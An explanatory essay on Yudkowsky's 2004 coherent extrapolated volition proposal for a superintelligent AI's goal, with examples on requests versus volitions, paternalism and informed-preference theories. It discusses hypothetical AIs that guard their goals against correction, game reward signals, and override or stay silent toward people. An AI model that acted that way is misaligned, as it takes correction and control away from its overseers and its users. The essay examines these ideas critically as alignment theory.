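# Coherent Extrapolated Volition: Yudkowsky's 2004 Proposal and Its Parts

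## What the proposal says and what question it answers

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming its builders knew how to make it do what they intended. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the proposal in an essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), whose working title was "Collective Volition". In May 2004 he was a Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He posted the essay on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, and announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004).

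The institute intended to build this AI. Its director, Tyler Emerson, reported that month in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson 2004) that it planned to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence as a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. The team had two confirmed members, and the institute was trying to raise $10,000 in matching funds towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. It had promised not to start until it had a good enough theory of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI that is safe and acts for people's good. He had been working on that theory since at least *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and the 2004 essay updates the part about what the AI is for.

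Two ideas matter most here, superintelligence and self-modification. A superintelligence is a machine much smarter than the smartest human. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) defines "smarter" as more skilled at reaching goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A superintelligence whose goal was to maximize the number of paperclips would be extremely good at making them, and its skill would give it no reason to stop. Self-modification means that the AI can rewrite its own code. A better version is better at making the next one, so the process might escape its makers' control. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

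Self-modification also makes early mistakes hard to undo. A machine that scores possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected score would judge any change to its scoring rule by its current rule. By that rule, the change would nearly always lower the expected score. Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would not let anyone tamper with its goal, so the goal must either be right at the start or include a way to correct it.

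### Three problems, and which comes first

Yudkowsky divides Friendly AI into three problems.

1. Keeping a goal the same while the AI rewrites itself. He thought this relatively straightforward in theory.
2. Choosing something good for the AI to do. CEV is an answer to this problem only, and he put its theoretical difficulty about midway between the other two.
3. Designing a goal that does not wipe out the human species by accident. "This is the hard part," he writes.

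Choosing a good goal for an AI and avoiding an accidentally lethal one are separate problems that are easy to confuse. Suppose the builders want an AI that pleases its users, which is a decent goal, and they give it a reward button that users press when they are pleased. Yudkowsky worries that such an AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger numerical representations of total reward instead of pursuing the goal the builders intended.

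That is why he ranks the choice of goal below the engineering. It is "a life-or-death problem, but not *the* life-or-death problem", because without the engineering, a kind designer and a cruel one would both end up with a dead solar system. The goal is also the easiest part to explain. He compares it to saying why you want to fly to London, rather than explaining how a Boeing 747 works. People therefore argue about it endlessly, which he regarded as a danger to the actual work. Anyone who wanted to speculate on SL4 about what CEV would decide had to donate to the institute, $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity, though people could point out problems for free.

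Yudkowsky wrote the essay anyway because he thought he owed people an account of his plans, and because a project that fails at the last step has still failed. He says most successful revolutions go wrong afterwards, when the time comes to be nice.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this ranking left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he pointed out that Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense had far more money, and that a CEV project that shut itself down safely would do nothing to stop them from building something else. Hibbard seems to be right on this point, because Yudkowsky's essay assumes that his team finishes first and offers no plan for the case in which it doesn't.

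### Why not a list of principles

An alternative to Coherent Extrapolated Volition is to write down good rules for an AI to follow. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the famous example. That spring the institute was preparing a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. Yudkowsky calls such proposals the "Four Great Moral Principles", or sometimes the Ten Commandments. He expects most of them to fail because of bad engineering, and he thinks the rest would fail even if the engineering worked.

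The smiley-face example illustrates bad engineering. Somebody trains an AI with pictures of smiling humans as the reward, hoping that it will make people happy. But the training rewards a visual pattern, and the easiest way to get a lot of that pattern is to tile the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. The AI would appear to work until it had the power to do this. An earlier version of the example comes from an exchange with Hibbard, who had proposed that an AI should learn to value human happiness as it shows in faces, voices and body language. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) reproduces Yudkowsky's reply that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy that goal too.

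Hibbard replied in 2005 that this assumes a superintelligence worse than ordinary people at telling a human from a doll. That seems to miss the point, since a machine could know that a mannequin is not a person and build it anyway, if its training had fixed its goal on the face. Whether training would do that is an empirical question, and neither man had evidence. In an exchange in Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky calls the problem general to learning from labelled examples and from rewards, and Hibbard answers that Yudkowsky has not demonstrated a general problem. Hibbard's better complaint was that Yudkowsky's own proposal needs an AI that reads human minds correctly, and that the essay does not explain how it would do this where other systems fail.

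Now suppose that the engineering goes well. Yudkowsky writes what people care about as a sum, where *x* is a possible outcome and each term is one human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …

The programmers manage to copy ten of these terms into the AI, with small errors, as V₁ to V₁₀. Those errors will cause some disagreement, but far more will come from the terms the programmers left out, "U₁₁(x) through U₂₄₅(x)". The AI's sum doesn't include those terms, so the AI will give up any amount of them for a small gain in the ten it has. Yudkowsky mentions Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain but disregard liberty.

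Yudkowsky uses 245 to mean "hundreds". He did not count the drives, and he admits that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions at all. Neither concession undermines the argument, but it does assume an AI strong enough to push the world to extremes. Ten sensible rules might work very well for a weak machine. He adds that most people who propose lists would copy ten sentences rather than ten drives, and those sentences make sense only to a listener who already has human emotions.

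A longer list does not obviously help. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement by Yudkowsky on a site for explanatory articles, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which begins with life, consciousness and activity. That list has dozens of entries and is still incomplete. A single well-argued moral theory does not obviously help either. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that enforces one moral code literally across the universe. Told to maximize pleasure, it makes endless copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. Told to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everybody.

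Yudkowsky was most bothered that nobody who had a list of values for an AI seemed to ask what would happen if the list was wrong. He proposed instead that the AI work out from people themselves what they would want, including what they would want corrected.

### The defining sentence

The essay uses "volition" for what a person wants in the sense that survives correcting their mistakes, and "decision" for what they choose or ask for now. The procedure that takes facts about people and returns an estimate of their volition is the "dynamic". With those words in hand, Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition in one long sentence, "in poetic terms". It describes our wish if we

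- "knew more": correct people's factual mistakes and see what they would ask for then;
- "thought faster": give them more time and more brainpower for the same question;
- "were more the people we wished we were": give less weight to the impulses that they would rather be without;
- "had grown up farther together": let these imagined people go on living and arguing with one another, instead of improving each one alone;

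and it then limits what the AI may do with the result:

- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where people might come to want several different things, leave the options open;
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": act on what many people would clearly want and few would strongly oppose;
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": let people's own judgment settle which of their desires count;
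- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": let the dynamic rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Several of these phrases are less precise than they sound. Yudkowsky "arbitrarily" declares that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter. He also says the last clause stands for the dynamic's power to rewrite itself, though its wording doesn't suggest this. On Arbital he replaces the poetic wording with three conditions, none of which corresponds to growing up together. People know everything the AI knows, they consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and they know themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

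The word "coherent" is also easy to misread. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's short wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that it means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated volition. He is not claiming that anyone's extrapolated volition is coherent. Arbital gives the example that nearly everybody, however well informed, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI would therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

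"We" in the sentence means all humans now alive, "those billions now in existence", and the programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. This group, called the extrapolation base, excludes future generations, the dead and animals, though they can still matter through what living people would want for them. Some writers also use CEV for the idealized wishes of a single person, with no AI involved, which is a different and much narrower idea.

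### A goal without a method

The essay contains no design. Yudkowsky writes, "This says what I currently want. It doesn't say how to do it." In place of a method, he has the AI take in a person's brain state, do "something complicated", and produce an estimate of the person's volition. He thinks it would be hopeless to write this as an ordinary program, so the builders would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it.

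Yudkowsky does say what the AI should estimate, for example what someone would believe if they were given new knowledge, thought for a year, and then had fifty more years to grow up. The AI wouldn't put anyone through this. It would model people in as much detail as it needed to guess the result, which makes the question a factual one, though extremely difficult. The institute claimed progress on the other problems, but Hibbard noted in 2005 that it had published no details of its plan to prove that an AI's goal would stay fixed.

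Calling the extrapolated volition the AI's "goal" can mislead. A reader on SL4 took the volition to be data that the AI looks up and then tries to satisfy, and Yudkowsky (2004) corrected him in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wishes could succeed perfectly by altering humans until their wishes were easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky instead wanted an AI that treats its own decision-making as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, including decisions about the AI's own code. He admitted that he did not yet know how to define this formally.

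### What is right, what an AI should do, what will happen

The proposal describes a goal for an AI, which would act on what humanity would agree about, though readers often take it for a theory of morality. Yudkowsky also has a similar-sounding moral theory, which Arbital covers separately in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. In that theory, to ask what is right is, roughly, to ask what an idealized version of yourself would want, so a thing can be wrong even if nobody knows that it is. The 2004 essay comes close to this when he says that he takes the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and calls it the right one. But he attaches no moral force to what humanity would agree about. "A CEV has no moral authority," he tells a reader who asks what happens if someone disagrees with it, and he feels no obligation to change his own opinions to match. Building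 it would be his "attempt not to be a jerk". A person could therefore reject his moral theory and still accept the goal as fair to everyone, or accept the theory and think the goal far too hard for a first attempt, as Yudkowsky himself later came to say.

An extrapolation estimates what people would want after improvements they may never go through, so the proposal is not a forecast, though phrases like "our future selves" make it sound like one. Arbital gives two reasons why predicting what people will think in a thousand years would not be a substitute. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and without the AI people might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step, which people's extrapolated wishes could then replace with something else entirely, and he tries not to treat it as a picture of how the world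 will be run.

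## Fred and the two boxes: the difference between a request and a volition

Coherent extrapolated volition only makes sense if people can want something other than what they ask for. Yudkowsky introduces this idea with an example. Exactly one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks you for box A. You know that it is in box B.

Fred's decision is to take box A. His volition is for box B, which he wants in a sense even while asking for A. People already talk this way. If you knew the diamond was in box B, you would say "Fred wants box B". You wouldn't add that you had worked out what a better-informed Fred would choose, although that is roughly what you did.

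### What is wrong with giving Fred box A

Fred asked for box A, but Yudkowsky's intuition is that giving it to him wouldn't be helping. Yudkowsky states the problem in four ways.

1. Disappointment: Fred is unhappy when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
2. Regret: you can predict that if Fred takes A he will wish he had taken B, and that if he takes B he will be satisfied.
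3. Description: Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and asked for box A only because he guessed that it was that box.
4. Knowledge: if Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

Yudkowsky doesn't pick one of the four, and for Fred he doesn't need to, because they all favour box B. In other cases they give different results. Suppose box A contains a piece of glass, cut so well that Fred will never find out it isn't a diamond. He opens it, is delighted, and never wishes he had chosen differently. If only disappointment or regret matters, nothing has gone wrong. But Fred wanted a diamond and doesn't have one, and he would have taken box B if he had known.

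A person can also regret getting something that didn't disappoint them. Arbital describes vegetarians who would find pepperoni the tastiest pizza topping, and counts serving it to them as unhelpful. Such a person might enjoy the slice more than any other and still wish afterwards that nobody had given it to them.

A friend asks you to bring them orange juice from the refrigerator. You find none, but there is some lemonade, so you bring that. "Orange juice" accurately described what your friend wanted, but if you went by that description, you would come back with nothing. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had seen what was in the refrigerator. Your friend may never have thought of what they "really" wanted as something cold and sweet, and you would only arrive at that phrase by imagining what they would choose. This is what Arbital means by extrapolating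 a volition. You take your model of your friend's mind, give it better information, and work out what your friend would ask for.

The proposal's "knew more" builds on the knowledge version, which leaves open how much the imagined person should know. In Fred's case, that knowledge is one simple fact, the location of the diamond. But suppose box A contains a letter from his dead brother. If the imagined Fred knows only where the diamond is, he takes box B, but if he knows everything about both boxes, he may well take A.

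In another version of the refrigerator case, the orange juice is poisonous, and Arbital adds in brackets that your friend isn't trying to poison themselves. Without that condition, your friend might still ask for the juice after learning about the poison, in which case you would need a reason other than their ignorance to refuse.

### Six ways to help

Knowing what Fred wants doesn't tell you what to do about it. Yudkowsky lists six things a helper could do and doesn't rank them.

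| What you do | Does Fred get the diamond? | Who picks the box? | What does Fred learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise him to ask for box B | If he believes you | Fred | That you think he is wrong |
| Open both boxes and let him look | Yes | Fred | Where the diamond is |
| Hand him box B | Yes | You | That he was wrong, once he opens it |
| Destroy box A with a flamethrower | If he then takes B | You, in effect | Perhaps nothing |
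| Quietly move the diamond into box A | Yes | Fred | Nothing |
| Let him take box A | No | Fred | Perhaps to be more careful |

Moving the diamond into the box Fred chose is the oddest of these. He gets the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, so his decision and his volition are both satisfied. He also leaves thinking he is good at guessing, and may bet more on the next pair of boxes.

One reason to let Fred make his own mistake is that it might teach him to choose more carefully. This reason has to appeal to something he wants besides the diamond, such as being better at choosing, because he would choose box B today if he knew where the diamond was. Whether he regrets the mistake also depends on when you ask him, since he might be annoyed this afternoon and glad in a year. The mistake has to be one he can recover from, so this reason wouldn't justify letting a friend drink the poisoned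 juice to teach him to check labels.

In all six, the helper goes by Fred's own wish for the diamond. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between thinking a person mistaken by a standard internal to their own point of view, which can include their "true" or "ideal" self, and by a wholly external standard. If you kept the diamond from Fred because you find jewellery vulgar, you would be using an external standard. Yudkowsky's volition is supposed to be an internal one, even when the helper takes the choice away from Fred.

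Whether the helper should take the choice away is a separate question, and many people seem to treat it as one. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, put more than 14,000 Americans in a position much like the helper's. Each could intervene when a stranger was about to choose between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Participants knew that the stranger preferred the gamble only because they were wrong about the odds. When participants could tell the stranger the correct odds, about 85% did. When they could only remove the choice and give the stranger the $4, about a third did. It made little difference whether the stranger had miscalculated or been given false information.

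In a second experiment, some helpers had to pick one of the two bonuses for the stranger instead of leaving the choice open, and about 70% picked the $4. So a lot of people agree about what the stranger would want but still don't want to impose it. The researchers estimate that 34% of people are like this, while 53% care only about how well off the stranger ends up. This is evidence about what people are willing to do with a few dollars at stake, and it doesn't settle what they ought to do. I would expect different numbers if the risky option could kill the stranger.

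The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Stuart Mill's example of a person who is about to walk across a damaged bridge and can't be warned because he speaks only Japanese. A "soft paternalist", who allows interference only where it is necessary to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably, would stop him by force. You can talk to Fred, so this view doesn't justify using the flamethrower.

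### Genies that grant wishes literally

The helper in these cases understands Fred and wishes him well, but a genie that grants literal wishes may do neither. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie's bottle with three wishes to lock it in a box under the bed, unless the genie pays attention to their volition as well as their decision. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions an older example of the problem, the myth of Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered but could not die.

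Yudkowsky returned to genies in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that has no mind and makes whatever outcome you specify more likely. You ask for your mother to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

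Fred describes what he wants correctly but is wrong about a fact. If you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, you have the facts right, but your wish leaves out nearly everything you care about, such as her being alive, unhurt and not terrified. Adding rules to the wish won't fix it, because you can't foresee every way it could come true. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria for judging outcomes, and with that genie you wouldn't need to make a wish.

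Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in May 2024 because people were citing it as a prediction that a superintelligence wouldn't be able to understand human values. He says the essay was about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much you would have to get a superintelligence to want. As with the mannequins, a genie could understand the wish and still grant it badly.

### Why people shouldn't do this to their friends

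Anyone who accepts this has an excuse for ignoring what other people say they want. Yudkowsky warned about this in the 2004 essay, under the heading "Obvious Moral Hazard of Volitionism as Philosophy". In everyday life, he writes, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too bad at predicting each other and too inclined by evolution to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests shouldn't be believed. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children.

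The lemonade passes this test because your friend would agree as soon as you explained. Telling Fred about box B also passes, but burning box A fails if Fred has listened to you and still wants it.

Some evidence supports both of Yudkowsky's reasons. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of their helpers cared only about the stranger's welfare but judged it in a way that didn't match the stranger's own preferences, even though the researchers had told them what those preferences were. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in which students projected their own preferences about waiting for money onto other people and were often willing to remove options they considered impatient. Both results suggest that a person who says "this is what he would really want" is often describing their own preferences, though neither shows that the tendency evolved.

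Calling a procedure "extrapolated volition" does not prevent this. Yudkowsky points out that he could give that name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### Why an AI might be different

The essay gives only a brief reason for treating an AI differently: "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies. Different precautions apply." I think the missing argument is that both reasons for the warning concern human defects. A superintelligence might predict Fred far better than his friends can, and it needn't have inherited the urge to run other people's lives. The builders would have to establish that both are true of their particular AI, and superintelligence wouldn't guarantee the second.

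In one of the essay's cases, somebody gives a genie to Fred, who is now a hunter-gatherer and has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred makes a dangerous wish, and the genie tries to explain the danger. Fred indignantly tells it to stop its insolent backtalk and follow orders, so it grants the wish. Yudkowsky doesn't think giving Fred this genie counts as helping him, and he sees little moral distinction "between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet".

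Yudkowsky seems right that the genie shouldn't have obeyed. But the case supports much less than a general permission for an AI to overrule people. Fred cut the argument off rather than hearing it and disagreeing, so even the rule for friends wouldn't have settled the matter in his favour. The extrapolation is also short, since the guess that Fred doesn't want to die is about as safe as the guess that he wants the diamond. And the genie could refuse, which would leave Fred no worse off than before he had a genie. Refusing a wish is quite different from granting another one that the genie thinks Fred ought to have made.

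A harder case would be one where the choice won't kill Fred, and he listens to the whole argument, understands it and still says no, but the genie predicts that he will change his mind in ten years. A human friend should leave him alone. Yudkowsky is less definite about what an AI should do. A person's immediate decision "does count for something", but the extrapolation may override it if their future self would predictably "shriek in horror". He expects overrides to become less necessary as people grow wiser and their decisions come to match their volitions, until they could just vote directly.

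Yudkowsky also gives up one of Fred's protections against a pushy friend, which is that the friend has to explain himself. When a reader asked about people disagreeing with the AI, he suggested that complete silence might be an appropriate response. He guessed that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would do harm, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated volitions for answers. That is a reasonable worry about people's independence, but silence also makes mistakes harder to catch, and he admits in the same answer that the extrapolation could be wrong.

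Later advice is more cautious. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AIs by how much they read into their instructions, from taking them literally up to extrapolated volition. One step below the top is an AI that notices when further knowledge might change the user's mind. Unless its builders trust its model of the user a great deal, this AI should warn the user rather than do what it thinks the user would have said. One danger is that users may stop checking an AI that gets things right 99% of the time. A related reason to prefer an AI that carries out limited orders, according to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, is that it can ask questions before and during the task.

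This is close to the rule for friends, but it fits poorly with the 2004 case, because a genie that warns you and then does as you say is the one Yudkowsky compared to a bullet. The difference may be who gives the orders. Arbital is discussing users who check an AI's plans and know that it can be dangerous, while Fred has no idea what he is holding. According to a summary reposted in *Seq Rerun Devil's Offers* (MinibearRex, 2013), Yudkowsky doubted in a 2008 post that a superintelligence is helping people when it offers them huge, dangerous temptations they would never have met on their own. On that view, the mistake was giving Fred the bottle, before he made any wish.

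## Fred is asked to design an AI: "knew more" and "thought faster"

Fred, the hunter-gatherer who told the genie to stop its backtalk, also appears in the 2004 essay where Yudkowsky asks what Fred's volition is for the code of a Friendly AI. Here Fred comes from the Islets of Langerhans, which are actually clusters of cells in the pancreas. He wouldn't understand the question, so he has no decision for anyone to correct.

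In the diamond case, you only have to imagine Fred with one different belief. When Fred is asked to design an AI, no single change of belief would enable him to answer.

### What Fred would have to learn

Fred would have to learn many facts, new skills, and whole subjects that don't exist on the Islets. He would have to think about where the human species might go, answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Yudkowsky guesses that even a successful crash course would take years.

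The moral questions differ from the rest because information alone may not answer them. Fred already knew that he wanted the diamond, so he only had to learn where it was. If the question is how much an AI should care about strangers on the other side of the world, you can tell Fred about the strangers, but he still has to decide how much they matter to him, and he may never have thought about that before.

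Years of education could also go many different ways. Yudkowsky imagines "Everett branches" of Fred, the separate versions of him that would exist if the world keeps splitting, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds. These Freds wouldn't write identical code and would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize them, since they would have rejected so much of what people on the Islets believe.

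Yudkowsky thinks that today's Fred has some wishes about AI. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that tiled the solar system with paperclips. This guess is safe because Fred would still have that wish however he was educated. But the wish only rules out one kind of AI, so it gives very little help in deciding what code to write.

### Three ropes and a teddy bear

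"Thought faster" covers the case where Fred has all the facts but hasn't had time to use them. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants a banana and plans to get it with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, this person would see a simpler way to get it, using three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer that.

The extra week changes the plan but not the goal, so the person would probably agree as soon as they saw the better plan. More thinking can also change a goal. Arbital's example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. It is harder to be sure that this is an improvement, because a long talk can change someone's mind by wearing them down as well as by giving them good reasons.

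Yudkowsky includes "smarter" under "faster" when it means a straightforward change to the way a person already thinks, such as giving the same mental processes more neurons or more computing power. You could have reached the teddy-bear plan yourself, but you might not be able to follow an answer that takes a much bigger brain. He counts such answers as more distant, where distance is roughly how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to your present self. A later case explains how distance limits what the AI may do.

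### The upgrade as a question of fact

A reader, Christian Rovner, asked whether extrapolating meant treating present and past humans as data and extending the trends. Yudkowsky said that he had individual minds in view. His answer, put together with some remarks elsewhere in the essay, gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Model a person's mind, from a complete readout of their brain or from whatever less detailed information the AI has.
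2. Define an upgrade, such as extra knowledge or extra years.
3. Estimate what the person would want after the upgrade.
4. Keep the whole range of likely results, because there may be no single answer even in principle.

The upgrade is imaginary and is meant to give the AI something definite to estimate. Yudkowsky has explained this with chess. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" doesn't help, because it can't work out which moves those are. But if you define a good move as one that leads to a won position however the opponent replies, a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly, and a real program can try to approximate that.

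The simplest version of the "knew more" calculation separates a person's values from their beliefs. Suppose a thirsty man thinks a glass of bleach is water. An accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. If the AI replaces the modeled man's beliefs about the glass with its own and leaves his values unchanged, the model predicts that he will ask for water.

Changing a person's beliefs while holding their values fixed works for the bleach and the diamond because the man and Fred already have the relevant value. Hunter-gatherer Fred has no settled value about AI code, so the calculation has nothing to hold fixed. Yudkowsky accepts that even in ordinary cases, an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent wishes out of it would not be trivial.

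The model might not need to be very detailed. Yudkowsky thinks the fine details of each mind may add nothing but uncertainty, and the AI is estimating the wishes of a population. The AI might be 99% sure that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something, without knowing what any one of them would say. He doubts that any AI could predict that you will walk into a particular barbershop in Spokane five years from now.

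Another worry is that the AI could model a person in so much detail that the model is itself a person, whom the AI would then be creating and perhaps deleting. Yudkowsky replies that he can imagine people, at least roughly, without creating them. He admits that a ban on conscious models might limit the AI's accuracy and bias the result on certain moral questions, including which models are conscious. He leaves the problem open and says to ask him again in a year.

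He worries less that a machine might be unable to predict human moral judgment at all, for instance because carbon atoms have "hidden superpowers" that silicon lacks. In that case, the AI would detect that its predictions were failing, and the attempt would end early and harmlessly. That seems right for predictions about people as they are, since the AI can compare those with what people do. It can also check small upgrades by telling people a fact and seeing whether they choose differently. But it can't observe a Fred who has had fifty extra years and a new education, so it would be relying on its model where the model is hardest to test.

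### Everything the AI knows

In the later version on Arbital, people know everything the AI knows. This settles the case of the letter from Fred's dead brother, because if the AI knows that the letter is in box A, the imagined Fred knows it too. But this Fred knows far more than one who has taken a crash course, and today's Fred would find him much stranger.

Arbital also has people consider all the arguments, but its companion page on the moral theory excludes those that merely hack the brain, such as a rotating spiral pattern that changes a person's mind without giving them any reason. Arbital separates valid arguments from hacks by the standards that people themselves would endorse. People also revise those standards as they learn, and Fred's may be quite different after his education.

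In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky deals with a similar circle when a reader, Samantha Atkins, suggests that the best goal might belong to a few unusually wise people. He asks how the AI could know who is wise except by looking at people's own judgment of wisdom. Since you can't ask someone which definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier, he proposes asking what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then asking the wiser person who results, and so on, while keeping track of how far you have gone. Knowledge and speed can go first because they seem to require the least agreement about what counts as an improvement.

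"Knew more" and "thought faster" still require some value judgments. Arbital describes even "know more" as seemingly complicated and value-laden. Fred might want one thing after hearing how many people died in a war and another after meeting their families, though neither would give him false information. Yudkowsky suggests there that the builders may first have to make an AI that understands what they mean by such words, and then tell it to carry out the extrapolation.

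### The trouble with a fully informed Fred

Philosophers had argued about imagined, better-informed people long before 2004. Arbital names the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's moral theory. On such a theory, what is good for you is roughly what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue, which can differ from what that version would want for itself. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but a version of you who already knew everything wouldn't want to look it up.

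In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel published four objections to theories of this kind, and they apply to Fred's education as well.

His first objection is that there are too many advisors. Fred's outlook changes over time, so a fully informed version of him at thirty may disagree with one at fifty, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

Two more objections start from the idea that you can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one can make you unfit to judge another fairly. The advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and then remember them all at once. Sobel doubts that suddenly remembering a life gives you the view you had while living it. He also thinks the process might drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane may not help, because anyone who could do so might be too unlike Fred to advise him.

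The fourth is that the advisor might see Fred's ordinary life the way we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Fred would be better off dead.

One defence is that the AI needs only a good enough estimate of what is good for a person, whereas an ideal advisor theory defines it, so one absurd answer counts against the theory. Yudkowsky can use this defence for his AI proposal but not for his moral theory, which is also a definition.

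Another defence borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI models many Freds, who start from different times and develop in different ways, instead of one Fred who lives every life. Some of them form a kind of parliament, where they vote and trade. Nobody has to forget anything, and members can bargain over their disagreements. But no member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the lives of the others. If most of the possible educations would drive Fred mad, a randomly selected parliament could be made up of mad Freds.

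Yudkowsky also answered Sobel. He said he had planned for many voices from the start, which is why the original essay has the AI work out a range of possibilities. He called the parliament the best model anyone had offered. He dismissed the memory problem because an AI can estimate Fred's wishes without forgetting anything.

Yudkowsky found it much harder to say how to compare lives, and disputed that the person who has lived a life is always the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that craving to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge the addict's experiences by his present values, including how much he cares about his future self. He admitted that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere. If Fred's education leaves him with a passion for mathematics that today's Fred finds pointless, somebody has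 to decide whether that passion is more like heroin or more like learning where the diamond is. Fred's present values might be too narrow to settle this, and the values he would end up with might be unreliable because they are what is being judged.

Yudkowsky's reply about the advisor who recommends death is more convincing. People tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and in experiments this makes their choices inconsistent. Any process that makes Fred's wishes consistent would have to remove this loss aversion. The advisor would then judge Fred's life by what it is like for Fred, instead of by how far it falls below the advisor's own, and would see improvements to it as gains.

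### The order of the lessons

Suppose one course for Fred begins with what happened to hunter-gatherers when strangers arrived, and another begins with vaccines, but both eventually cover the same facts. After the first course, Fred might want an AI that keeps outsiders away, and after the second, he might want one that brings doctors.

Arbital gives an example of this kind, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could work out what they would ask for if they understood that their preferences were circular, but the answer might vary widely depending on how you explained it to them. In that case you could fall back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

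The same idea gives a reply for Fred. The AI would estimate the results of many different courses and use only what they had in common, leaving everything else open. This might not amount to much more than the wish not to be paperclips. Yudkowsky thought a little agreement might be enough, since his guess was that people would want only "emergency first aid" from the AI and would make the rest of their decisions themselves. (Whether more knowledge makes different people agree is a separate question, which comes up later.)

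But somebody has to choose the courses. If present-day university lecturers wrote all of them, the resulting Freds would agree with one another more than if the elders of the Islets wrote half, and the agreement would come partly from the choice of courses. Yudkowsky's general answer is to start from Fred's own judgment, but today's Fred might refuse every course that would lead him to give up his beliefs.

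The essay's closest case to this is a stubborn version of the man with the boxes. He won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this man's volition "muddled", or self-contradictory. That makes sense for him, since opening the box would show him his mistake. A Fred who refuses an education might live contentedly on the Islets and never be surprised, so it is less clear that his wishes contradict each other.

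### Requiring accuracy directly

Builders could also skip the imagined Fred and require the AI itself to know a lot and think well. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes a minimum standard for AI that no local preference can override. The AI should be competent and pursue competence only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. Cultures can differ about everything above that minimum.

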